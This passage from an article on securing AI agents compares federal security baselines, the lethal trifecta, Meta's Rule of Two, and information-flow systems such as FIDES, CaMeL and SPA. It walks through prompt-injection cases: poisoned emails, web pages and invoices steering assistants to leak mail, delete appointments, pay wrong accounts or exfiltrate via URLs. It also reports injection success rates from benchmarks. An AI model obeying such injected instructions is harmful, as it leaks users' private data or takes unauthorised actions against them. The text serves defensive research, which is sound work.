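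FIPS 199 fits agents badly in one respect, because it defines a loss of integrity only in terms of data, as the unauthorised modification or destruction of information. NIST acknowledged that running programs need protection too, but left them out of the rating for simplicity, assuming that the worst case for the information would cover them. For the payment agent, that assumption holds only if someone lists the payment orders the agent writes as a type of information. An analyst who listed only the public register might rate its integrity moderate, as NIST does for information on a public website, and miss that the agent can move money.

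### One baseline or three ratings

The next step for a civilian agency discards most of this detail. Under NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), known as FIPS 200, the agency reduces the three ratings to one by taking the highest:

*L* = max(*R*_confidentiality, *R*_integrity, *R*_availability).

Both agents are therefore high-impact systems. The impact level determines the baseline, a starting set of controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) provides one security baseline each for low, moderate and high impact, plus a privacy baseline that does not depend on the level. The archive agent and the payment agent start with the same security controls.

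NIST's reason is that the objectives depend on one another, and a compromise of one usually affects the others. In the attack on ChatGPT's memory feature, for example, corrupted memory led to leaked conversations. For the same reason, NIST does not sort its controls by objective. After choosing a baseline, an agency tailors it to the system by removing, adding or adjusting controls, and it can consider the objectives separately again at that stage.

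The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets rules for US military, intelligence and similar systems, instead has organisations keep the three ratings separate. Under its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), also called CNSSI 1253, the archive agent would be high-low-low and the payment agent low-high-low. The document's tables show which objectives each baseline control serves and the rating at which the control becomes necessary. CNSS argues that this makes the selection more specific and leaves less tailoring to do afterwards.

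The next table compares a few controls. The first column of answers applies to any high-impact civilian system, and the last two would apply if both agents were national security systems.

| Control | Objective in the CNSS tables | Civilian high baseline | Archive agent under CNSS | Payment agent under CNSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing exfiltration | Confidentiality | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separate subnets to isolate functions | Confidentiality | No | Yes | No |
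| Protection from malicious code | Integrity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checking that security labels sent with data are unaltered | Integrity | No | No | Yes |
| Least privilege | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Process isolation | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dual authorisation | In no baseline | No | No | No |

Keeping the confidentiality and integrity ratings separate changes only the subnets and the label checks here. CNSS assumes that insiders are a threat and that skilled attackers may already be inside the network, so it requires organisations to prevent exfiltration even where confidentiality is rated low. Protection from malicious code is also necessary at every integrity rating, so both agents get both controls.

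The gaps in the civilian baseline matter more, because an agency could follow FIPS 199 and FIPS 200 correctly and still lack the most direct protection against a leak from the archive or a false payment. A civilian agency running the archive agent would have to prevent exfiltration only if someone added that control during tailoring. Dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve an action, is the closest item in the table to having staff check each payment, and neither procedure includes it by default.

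Agencies can fill such gaps with an overlay, a ready-made set of adjustments for a particular technology or type of organisation. Subject experts agree on an overlay once, so each agency does not have to work out the same changes itself. Overlays are meant for systems that do not fit the assumptions behind the baselines. Those assumptions include several users and a network connection, but they do not mention a component that cannot reliably tell instructions from data. NIST began work on overlays for AI systems in August 2025, and the planned cases include single agents and groups of agents.

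### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The federal baselines apply to computer systems in general, but two simpler rules from 2025 are specifically for agents. Both describe combinations of powers that designers should avoid.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against letting one agent combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He points out that external communication is easy to grant by accident, because a tool that loads an image or offers the user a link to click can also send out stolen information. He lists more than a dozen commercial products in which researchers found this kind of flaw. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the way data could leave. But a user who connects tools from different vendors can recreate the combination, and no single vendor can prevent that.

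Ana's assistant has all three powers. It reads her mailbox, it processes a stranger's invitation and web page, and it sends messages. Removing any one of them would stop the theft of her bank statements, but at a price:

- Without access to the mailbox, the assistant could not find the invitation.
- If it read only messages from people Ana already knows, it might never see an invitation from a new organiser.
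- If it could not communicate externally, it could still update the calendar, but Ana would have to open the workshop page and reply herself.

Willison usually recommends the last option because he thinks it reduces usefulness the least. Unlike a filter for detecting attacks, it does not depend on a model classifying text correctly.

The trifecta rule guards only against data theft. Even if Ana's assistant could not contact anyone, an injected email could make it delete her appointments or save a false note in its memory.

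Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers some of this extra ground. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a file, a booking or an account balance. An agent that needs all three properties should not run on its own. A person must approve its actions, or the designers must find another reliable check.

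Meta applies the rule to several imaginary agents. A travel assistant searches the web and has access to the user's private details, so it has A and B. Its designers restrict C by asking the user to confirm every booking or payment, and by stopping the assistant from visiting web addresses it has composed itself. A research assistant browses freely and fills in forms, so it has A and C. To restrict B, it runs in a sealed-off browser without the user's logged-in accounts. A coding agent that changes internal systems has B and C, so a filter restricts A by keeping out material by untrusted authors. An agent may also switch from one pair to another partway through a session. For instance, it could browse the web and then open internal files, provided that it permanently loses the ability to communicate when it opens them.

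Under this rule, Ana's assistant also needs supervision or fewer powers. A new calendar entry now counts too, because it changes state. If the designers choose supervision, Ana would have to approve both the entry and the message to the organiser. She would also have to approve any deletion prompted by an injected instruction.

The payment agent is a harder case. Suppose grant applicants write their own project descriptions in the public register, and one of them plants an instruction that gets the agent to pay the wrong account. The money is lost even though the agent never saw any private data. The lethal trifecta does not apply, because access to private data is one of its three parts.

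Meta's rule was ambiguous about such cases at first. The original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe", including untrusted input with the power to change state. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule for going beyond data theft but objected to that label. He wrote that the pair can do harm without access to private systems or sensitive data, and that an exception for it would make the rule less simple. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, and that an agent without it can change only systems that don't matter for its user's security. An agent in a tight sandbox would be one example. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

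Under Ayzenberg's clarification, the payment agent has all three properties and needs supervision, because a payment system is plainly sensitive. But designers must now decide which systems are sensitive, and the rule gives them little help. An impact rating like the one in FIPS 199 would be a reasonable way to decide. The rule also doesn't cover some harms. An agent that reads web pages and posts on a public forum has no private data and may touch no sensitive system, yet an injection could make it post spam. Meta lists spam, agents' own mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems that the rule does not solve, and calls the rule a supplement to principles such as least privilege.

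### Controls for data, for actions and for both

Designers can compare controls by the harm that each would still let through. For Ana's assistant, the main options look like this:

| Control | Mainly protects | Use in Ana's assistant | Harm that could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outbound traffic | Data | It can contact only approved addresses | It deletes appointments |
| Limits on access to data | Data | It can search only recent mail | It leaks recent mail |
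| Confirmation | Actions | Ana approves each message and deletion | Ana approves a harmful request without reading it |
| Transaction limits | Actions | It can change only one appointment per request | It changes the wrong one |
| Undo | Actions | Ana can restore deleted appointments | A message has already reached a stranger |
| Least privilege | Both | It can add appointments but not delete them | It misuses the permissions it still has |
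| Isolation | Both | Code that it writes cannot reach the mailbox or the network | It misuses a tool outside the isolated area |

The division is not strict, since confirmation also protects data when the action is sending a private file. But the last column shows why a control that works well for one objective may do little for the other.

Lockdown Mode, a control that OpenAI began rolling out to ChatGPT users in June 2026, restricts network requests that could carry sensitive data to an attacker. According to OpenAI's help page, quoted by Willison in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the mode does not keep injections out of the material that ChatGPT reads, and an injection in an uploaded file could still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response. Someone who uses the mode while summarising a contract would be better protected against theft of the contract, but could still get a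 misleading summary. Willison likes the mode because fixed rules enforce the restriction, so an attacker cannot bypass it by persuading a model to ignore it. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not offer robust protection against a determined attacker trying to steal data.

Exceptions can make outbound rules ineffective. Anthropic had the same purpose when it restricted the web addresses that Claude could visit, but in July 2026 Willison described how a researcher had found an exception in the rules and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed that exception.

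Google's refund agent, published in 2026 as an open-source example, is mostly about protecting actions. It reads a customer's return request, writes a short program to calculate any deduction, and records the approved refund in a ledger. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes the test attack. A customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000 and to run code that would reveal secret settings on the server. Google assumes that the model may fall for this, so it puts three kinds of control outside the model:

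- A gateway checks requests and actions against fixed rules, including transaction limits, and can block the $10,000 refund before it happens.
- Each change to the ledger carries a cryptographic signature from the agent that made it.
- The agent's code runs in a sandbox without network access, with limits on memory and processor use, and stops after five seconds.

These controls protect different things. The signature shows which agent made a change and reveals any later tampering, so it protects the ledger's data integrity and helps against repudiation. It would not stop a hijacked agent from signing a fraudulent refund with its own valid key. The transaction limit stops a refund that is far too large, but a customer who talked the agent into refunding a $149 order without returning the goods might stay within it. The sandbox mainly protects the server, its secrets and, through the time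 limit, its availability.

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, an online questionnaire, covers a wider set of controls. It explains how each one helps against rogue actions or data disclosure, the two main risks Google identifies for agents. It presents activity logs, human oversight, and input and output screening as helping against both risks, and least privilege, safety training for the model, and policy limits inside tools as helping only against rogue actions. It presents no control as helping only against data disclosure.

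CNSS, by contrast, links least privilege to both confidentiality and integrity. Google asks, under least privilege, whether an agent can access "only the data and tools it actually needs", so it clearly means to protect confidentiality too. The difference probably arises because Google counts some leaks as rogue actions. Designers who compare lists of controls therefore need to check what each publisher means by an action, or they may wrongly conclude that a control does nothing for confidentiality.

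The broadest advice comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. It describes access to private data as "equally concerning" as agents taking consequential actions outside their intended scope, so it does not rank the two objectives either. It does distinguish deterministic controls, which apply a fixed rule, from probabilistic ones, such as classifiers that estimate whether a text is an attack. Sandboxes, limits on files and rules for outbound traffic are deterministic, as is CaMeL, a design that tracks where data came from and blocks forbidden uses of it.

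The Frontier Model Forum explains why isolation and least privilege serve both objectives. An injection may do little harm to an agent in a tight sandbox with few permissions. If the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords, an attacker could use the same injection to steal data or make unauthorised changes to systems. These controls limit what a hijacked model can reach, so designers do not need to predict whether an attacker will try to steal data or change it. They are a sensible place to start when a team can't agree which objective matters more.

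### The costs of the controls

All of these controls limit the agent. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that Lockdown Mode is "not meant for everyone" because it reduces what ChatGPT can do. He recommends it to people whose identity, work or data puts them at higher risk. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that fixed rules restricting an agent's scope may not balance security and usefulness well on their own, so it suggests combining them with classifiers. Adding classifiers restores some usefulness but reintroduces the uncertainty that fixed rules avoid.

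Least privilege makes routine work less convenient. An agent could hold each permission only during the task that requires it. The Forum thinks this is promising, especially for risky uses, but points out that much of an agent's value lies in recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar every day from an inbox. If Ana had to grant access to her mailbox and calendar every morning, she might prefer to do the job herself. But if she granted permanent access, an attacker could use it at any time.

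The best evidence on the drawbacks of controls concerns human approval. Google calls giving the user the final word "a powerful safeguard" against rogue actions and disclosure. In a study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command while 1,053 paid developers worked through a session. The developers did not know what the study was measuring, and only 13.6% refused the command. Anthropic's automatic alternative, auto mode, would have blocked 89% of the same actions.

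Developers in a paid study may care less about the damage than they would on their own machines, so the refusal rate could be higher in ordinary work. But the rate would have to be several times higher to make approval a dependable control. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but points out that 11% of the dangerous actions would still have gone through. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

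The result is a problem for the Rule of Two, which depends on human approval, or an equally reliable check, for agents that combine all three risky properties. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning. It also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as agents meant to work in the background without interrupting the user. Meta is researching the use of other agents as supervisors, but for now it prefers ordinary software limits and human approval.

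The Frontier Model Forum worries that approvals people click through can create an illusion of oversight, and that checking every output becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel. It raises the possibility of letting routine steps run automatically and involving a person only when an action is consequential or sensitive, or when the agent has low confidence in it. For Ana, this could mean approving a message to a stranger but not a new calendar entry, which she can easily delete. The Rule of Two treats both actions the same, because both count under property C. Designers who follow it literally would ask Ana about both unless they had another reliable check. Each unnecessary question makes her more likely to approve the next one without reading it.

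## Formal models of confidentiality and integrity in agents

An agent could ask its user fewer questions if the software around the model could determine which actions are safe. Information-flow control attempts this by labelling data by how secret and trustworthy it is, and blocking any flow that breaks a policy on those labels. The idea dates from the 1970s, and several research groups have built agents around it since 2025.

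### The Bell–LaPadula and Biba rules

In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, published a model of confidentiality in which secret data must not flow to anyone who lacks the authority to read it. A program that has read a secret file therefore must not write to a public one, even if its output looks harmless, because the secret could be hidden in it. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, published the equivalent rule for integrity, under which untrusted data must not influence anything that requires trusted input. Biba's rule is stricter than Clark and Wilson's, which lets a certified program accept untrusted data after validating it.

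Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, write the two rules as a pair. Let *C* be the secrecy of an item and *I* its trustworthiness. Information may flow from a source *s* to a destination *d* only if

*C*(*s*) ≤ *C*(*d*) and *I*(*d*) ≤ *I*(*s*).

For confidentiality, the destination must be cleared for data at least as secret as the source's, and for integrity, the source must be at least as trustworthy as the destination requires. The two rules have the same form, but the inequality is reversed.

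Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Purdue University, supplied the general mathematics in 1976. She arranged labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a definite combination. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, treats her axioms as the theoretical foundation for this family of models. The simplest lattice for an agent has two levels of secrecy (public and secret) and two of trust (untrusted and trusted), which makes four possible labels. Combined data takes the most restrictive level of each kind:

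(*c*₁, *i*₁) ⊔ (*c*₂, *i*₂) = (max(*c*₁, *c*₂), min(*i*₁, *i*₂)).

A summary of a secret, trusted report and a public, untrusted web page is labelled secret and untrusted, which is more restrictive than either source's label.

Two levels are often too coarse for real data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes labels that list the people who may read something. If Ana and the workshop organiser may read one message, and Ana and her accountant may read another, only Ana may read a summary of both. For integrity, the label can list everyone who might have written the data, and the label on combined data lists the writers of every source.

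### The rules applied to Ana's assistant

Costa and colleagues treat the user's request as trusted and public by default, so the context of Ana's assistant (everything in its prompt) starts with that label. The assistant then reads a private email, which makes the context secret, and a web page by an unknown author, which makes it untrusted. Any part of a prompt can influence a model's output, so the software has to label whatever the model proposes next as secret and untrusted too.

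Costa and colleagues define two policies for tool calls, which Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call *trusted action* and *permitted flow* in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Trusted action allows a consequential call only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. Permitted flow allows a call to send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

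Suppose that only Ana and the organiser may read the invitation, and that the context holds nothing else private. The designers count messages and calendar changes as consequential, but not fetching a page. Strictly, permitted flow would already have blocked the workshop page, because its address came from the email, so suppose also that Ana approved that one request. The policies then treat the assistant's next call as follows:

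| Proposed tool call | Permitted flow alone | Trusted action alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read another email | Allows | Allows | Allow |
| Fetch an address the model has composed | Blocks | Allows | Block |
| Delete an appointment | Allows | Blocks | Block |
| Create the entry Ana asked for | Allows | Blocks | Block |
| Message the organiser | Allows | Blocks | Block |
| Message a stranger | Blocks | Blocks | Block |

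The confidentiality policy does not block the deletion because no secret leaves the system. The integrity policy does not block the fetch, although the address could carry part of the email to an attacker's site. Both policies are therefore needed to block both harms, but no single call in the table needs both to stop it. Designers could also make the integrity policy block the fetch by counting fetches as consequential, but the assistant could then never open a page after reading a stranger's email.

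Kolluri and colleagues combine the policies more loosely for tools that send data, which may run if they satisfy either one. This allows the message to the organiser, who may read everything in the context. Ana can also share a private file with someone new, provided that the decision comes from a trusted context. However, a hijacked assistant could still send the organiser a rude refusal.

The fourth row shows the main practical problem. The assistant read an untrusted page to create a calendar entry, but because it read the page, it is no longer allowed to create the entry.

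### How FIDES keeps the planner's context trusted

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, tries to avoid this problem by hiding untrusted text from the planner, the part of the agent that uses a language model to choose the next tool call. One of their examples is close to Ana's case. An assistant reads the three latest emails and creates a calendar entry if one of them asks for a meeting. FIDES handles it in five steps:

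1. The user's request gives the context a trusted, public label. The planner asks to read the emails, and FIDES checks the call against the policy and runs it.
2. The email texts come back with an untrusted label. Adding them would make the context's label more restrictive, so FIDES stores them in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names.
3. The planner has a separate, quarantined model look for a meeting request in the variables. This model has no tools, and FIDES restricts its answer to yes or no.
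4. The planner inspects the answer. This brings untrusted data into its context, but the label records that the data is only a yes or a no. A policy can accept that, because one bit is too small to carry an injected instruction.
5. The planner has the quarantined model extract the meeting's details into another variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool. FIDES checks the label of the call and the labels of its contents separately, fills in the details and runs the call.

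The sender can influence whether the entry appears and what it says, but cannot make the planner delete an appointment or write to a stranger. The planner can read a whole email if necessary, but the context then becomes untrusted and later consequential calls fail. Willison proposed separating the planner from a quarantined model in 2023. FIDES adds labels to this design and hides only the data that would make the context's label more restrictive.

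Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of the agent's stored data that differ only in their secrets, written *d*₁ =_L *d*₂. Let *g* be the effect of one particular sequence of steps on the data. Explicit secrecy requires that

if *d*₁ =_L *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =_L *g*(*d*₂).

The property requires the public part of the result to stay the same whenever the agent takes the same steps with different secrets. It does not cover which steps the agent chooses. If Ana's assistant books a clinic visit only when her mailbox contains a certain diagnosis, someone who sees the booking learns about the diagnosis, even though the assistant copied no private text. A stronger property, non-interference, would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive because an agent could hardly do anything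 publicly visible after reading a secret. Their result also leaves out leaks through timing, treats the model as deterministic, and assumes that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) environments. They paired each task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The attacker knew which tools the agent had. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injections. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks switched off and none with them on.

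The count of zero successful attacks depends on how the researchers scored them. AgentDojo's own scorer still recorded three successes against FIDES with the checks on. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases by hand and discounted those in which the system had blocked the call, the policy permitted the action, or the injection had changed only the wording of some text. The first kind is a scoring error, but a user might well object to the other two. The result means that no attack in the benchmark broke the policies.

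### CaMeL and plans written in advance

CaMeL, another system from 2025, takes a different approach to protecting confidentiality and integrity. As Girrens and Wang describe it, a privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program before the agent reads any outside data. A quarantined model interprets emails and web pages while the program runs, but the privileged model never sees their contents. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy on those records. For example, a payment tool could require that the account number come from the user.

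For Ana's request, CaMeL could write a program that finds the invitation, opens its link, extracts the time, creates the entry and replies. An injected instruction could not add a step to this program. But Kolluri and colleagues point out that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas a FIDES planner can read a variable's contents and change its plan. If Ana asked her assistant to do whatever her manager's latest email requested, CaMeL could not write the program in advance. FIDES could read the email, but its policies would then block consequential actions unless the email had a trusted label.

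FIDES's policies compare labels by a general rule, while CaMeL's tool policies can express finer conditions. Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's guarantees then depend on each policy being correct and complete.

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA. In ELBA, the model writes programs in Haskell, where a program's type shows what side effects it can have. ELBA rejects a program with the wrong type before running it. For information-flow control, the required type confines the program to LIO, an existing library that tracks secrecy and trust as the program runs and stops forbidden writes. An ELBA program can read data and then have the model write another program, which must obey the same restrictions. This lets the agent adapt to what it reads.

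The comparison of ELBA and CaMeL used AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks and four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. With policies enabled, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the model, while CaMeL completed 4 to 6. ELBA took about three times as long because it calls the model more often. The systems enforced different policies, so the difference may not come entirely from their architecture.

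Both systems resisted all 105 combinations of task and attack even with their policies off, so this test could not show whether the policies work. Zhou and colleagues then altered ELBA so that any model that read an injection would obey it. Between 15% and 42% of the injections succeeded without policies, depending on the model, but none succeeded in 735 runs per model with policies on. This is better evidence for information-flow control than an ordinary benchmark score, because it doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks.

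ELBA can also protect data integrity when nobody is attacking. Zhou and colleagues had agents write bibliographies on 100 computer science topics. An ordinary agent with web search got details wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations. An ELBA agent that could write only entries fetched from a trusted database made no such errors in 925 citations.

### Labels that persist in memory

SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, would keep the assistant's memory note about Thursday marked as untrusted. It stores each result with its secrecy and trust labels and shows later planners only a description of the result. When a later plan uses the stored value, SPA restores the labels.

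In the paper's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. The invoice does not need to contain an instruction, because the user requested the payment. SPA would reject the payment plan, since the account number still has an untrusted label.

Like CaMeL, SPA writes the whole plan in advance, and it checks every flow in the plan before running any of it. A step that runs only when a secret or untrusted condition holds also inherits that condition's label. SPA would therefore catch the clinic booking that explicit secrecy allows, provided the booking service lacked the authority to receive the secret.

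Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's tasks into episodes of two to five requests that depend on earlier results. With information-flow control off, SPA completed 62.5% of the tasks and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. Turning it on reduced these rates to 35.3% and 0.2%. Even in a version that showed stored values directly to later planners, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used is a weak test of delayed attacks through memory. The experiment is therefore a good measure of how much the protection reduces task completion, but it provides little evidence about how much harm the protection prevents.

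### The cost in completed tasks

The next table shows the share of legitimate AgentDojo tasks that agents completed when they were not under attack, with information-flow policies off and on. The first two rows are averages that give the four environments equal weight. The rows come from three experiments with different models and tasks, so the fairest comparison is between the two columns within a row.

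| Agent | Tasks | Model | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | All | GPT-4o | 84% | 42% |
| FIDES | All | GPT-4o | 61% | 50% |
| SPA | All | GPT-5.4 nano | 53% | 29% |
| CaMeL | Slack | Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 29% |
| ELBA | Slack | Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 43% |

Turning the policies on reduces the number of tasks FIDES completes by less than it does for the ordinary agent, because FIDES's planner sees less untrusted text. But the variables make tasks harder, and with the policies off FIDES completes fewer tasks than the ordinary agent. A better model helps with this. When Costa and colleagues switched from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over an ordinary agent under the same policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. With GPT-4o, the ordinary agent did much better than FIDES on travel tasks even with the policies on. The policies barely affected it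 there, because many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no secret leaves.

Better models can't complete tasks that the policy forbids. About 44% of the banking tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads, and many of them ask it to read a file and follow the instructions in it. In SPA, the policy check stopped about 53% of runs, typically because a plan passed untrusted tool output to an action that required trusted input. The check reduced successful attacks on this benchmark only from 0.4% of runs to zero, so its benefit is mainly protection against attacks that the benchmark does not contain.

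Kolluri and colleagues think agents should be compared by human-in-the-loop load, the number of human approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes, rather than by how many tasks it completes. Products such as GitHub Copilot already ask for approval before many actions, so a system that can prove some actions safe may save the user work. The researchers also measure how many tasks an agent completes without any approvals.

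The agent Prudentia runs on top of FIDES and also protects confidentiality and integrity. Its planner receives the policies and the current labels, and must justify opening a variable first. It can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which relabels the data as trusted. If Ana receives an email with ten jobs for her assistant, she can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

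On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). Kolluri and colleagues also ran WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents, with 84 test cases on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Injections diverted ordinary agents in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model, but never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. The legitimate tasks were easy for Prudentia because its planner can post a comment or upvote a post without reading untrusted text.

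These approval counts rest on the assumption that a person would answer correctly, which most developers in Anthropic's study did not. People may answer more carefully when asked fewer questions, but an endorsement also covers more than a single approval. If Ana endorses the email with ten jobs without noticing an injection in it, the injection becomes trusted too.

### Systems that protect one objective

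Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI) protects only the integrity of actions. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) divides each tool call into parts that need separate authority. In Ana's case, the invitation could supply the date of a calendar entry once trusted code had checked it, but the invitation could not determine the tool, the recipient or whether the call should happen. If the content can itself do something, as a software patch or a database command can, a validator must approve its exact effect. CXI ties all these approvals to one record of the action, so an attacker cannot reuse an approval for something else.

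Santos-Grueiro ran a coding agent with CXI through 400 episodes and observed no unauthorised actions. The agent completed the task safely in 231 episodes. In 73 others CXI could not parse the model's output, in 61 the proposed change was not authorised, and in 35 the agent made an authorised change that did not complete the task. CXI does not track secrecy. It lets an agent quote untrusted text in a comment as long as the text has no further effect, so if a quoted log contained a password, the comment would publish it.

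FlowSeal has the opposite focus. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) consider an assistant that holds someone's private records and deals with an outsider who wants them. The outsider presents the disclosure as ordinary shared work, without injecting instructions, and the assistant doesn't recognise that it is disclosing private information. In one attack, the assistant's edits to a shared page revealed which facts were true, although it wrote nothing private. The three attacks extracted between 44% and 76% of the sensitive items when the defence was to instruct the model to check identities and obtain consent.

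FlowSeal labels records by their owner and intercepts every call that writes or shares data. If the assistant has read private records and the recipient is not authorised, a separate model compares the proposed output with the records and classifies it as "safe" or "blocked". FlowSeal reduced leaks from the same attacks to between 0.5% and 2.3%. The assistant still completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the least restrictive of the other defences.

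Shim and colleagues prove a version of the Bell–LaPadula rule for FlowSeal, in which no protected information reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model wrongly outputs "safe". To measure how much depends on that model, they replaced it with fixed answers during their shared-work attack. Always blocking reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to zero, partly because the simulated owners ignored requests for permission, while always allowing leaked 24.9% of the sensitive items. FlowSeal therefore relies on a fallible model to prevent leaks without also blocking harmless tasks.

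FlowSeal also withheld records it should have shared. In a test where the owner would consent if asked, it often failed to ask, and it delivered the requested records in 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% for four other defences. Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection to other defences. Because FlowSeal has no integrity labels, it would not stop an outsider from persuading the assistant to delete appointments.

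Costa and colleagues describe FIDES as using ordinary code to check each call against its labels, so the criticism that it leaves policy enforcement to the model seems to be a misreading. The model does choose which variables to open, but it cannot prevent the label from changing when it opens one.

### What labels cannot settle

All of these systems need someone to assign the labels. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company deploying an agent can't do the same, because it doesn't know which attacks it will face. For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. They suggest that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, but warn that relying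 on the classifier could weaken the guarantee.

Policies for tools are also easy to get wrong. Santos-Grueiro audited the policies for 24 kinds of action in CXI and found 18 problems in the first version, nine of them severe. Some policies accepted approvals written in ordinary language, which an attacker could imitate, and others treated content that could change a system as harmless data. If the people who design such a system make these mistakes, its customers will probably make them too, and the software will then enforce the wrong policy.

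Exceptions also require judgement. Ana may have a good reason to send a confidential contract to a new lawyer who is not on its list of readers. Kolluri and colleagues let users endorse untrusted data but offer no equivalent for making secret data public, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. They prefer to have the user approve the specific message. Even FIDES's exception for yes-or-no answers needs care, because a single bit can determine whether an invoice gets paid, although it cannot carry an instruction to steal a file.

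A label also does not show whether an action is what the user wanted. The assistant that emails the wrong Mike may decide to do so in a trusted context, and he may be an authorised reader. In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner never opened the untrusted transaction descriptions. It guessed from the amounts alone that a large transaction was suspicious, and changed the password. The agent had broken no policy, and the benchmark scored the task as complete. Kolluri and colleagues accept that information-flow control can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not as a check on a model's misunderstandings.

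Finally, text can mislead without triggering a forbidden action. The quarantined model in FIDES reads untrusted emails, so an injection can make it produce an empty or false summary. Costa and colleagues say that a stricter policy could require every part of a tool call to be trusted, but the assistant could then no longer forward a summary of a stranger's email. They also treat replies to the user as inconsequential, so FIDES does not check them by default. SPA can remove untrusted text from what it displays, but this would hide the contents of the invitation that Ana asked her assistant to read. If she believes a false summary saying that the workshop is cancelled, she may delete the entry herself, which a policy on tool calls cannot prevent.

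## Attack experiments sorted by security objective

Attack experiments can settle a small part of the argument over what to protect first. Researchers can inject two kinds of goal into the same agents, stealing data and taking harmful actions, and count which succeeds more often. Several groups have done this since 2024, with conflicting results.

### Direct harm and data theft in InjecAgent

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) paired 17 everyday requests, such as finding reviews of a dentist, with 62 attacker goals, giving 1,054 cases. Thirty of the goals were to harm the user directly, for example by transferring money or unlocking the user's front door. The other 32 were to steal data, for example by emailing the user's medical records to the attacker. The attacker controlled one piece of text that a tool returned, such as one of the dentist reviews. Researchers call this indirect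 prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker is the person talking to the agent.

A direct harm attack succeeded if the agent's next step was the harmful action. A theft attack took two steps, because the agent had to fetch the private data and then send it. The table shows success rates for four of the agents, as percentages of the cases where the agent gave a usable response.

| Agent | Direct harm | Data theft | Fetching the data | Sending it once fetched |
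|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted to use tools | 14.7 | 31.9 | 32.7 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4, fine-tuned to use tools | 2.9 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 100 |
| Claude 2, prompted | 7.5 | 14.8 | 26.5 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2 70B, prompted | 91.9 | 80.4 | 97.1 | 83.7 |

Theft succeeded more often than direct harm for 14 of the 20 agents that gave usable responses in most cases. This is surprising at first, since theft needs an extra step. For the prompted GPT-4, the chance of a complete theft was roughly

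*P*(fetch) × *P*(send, given fetch) = 0.327 × 0.977 ≈ 0.32,

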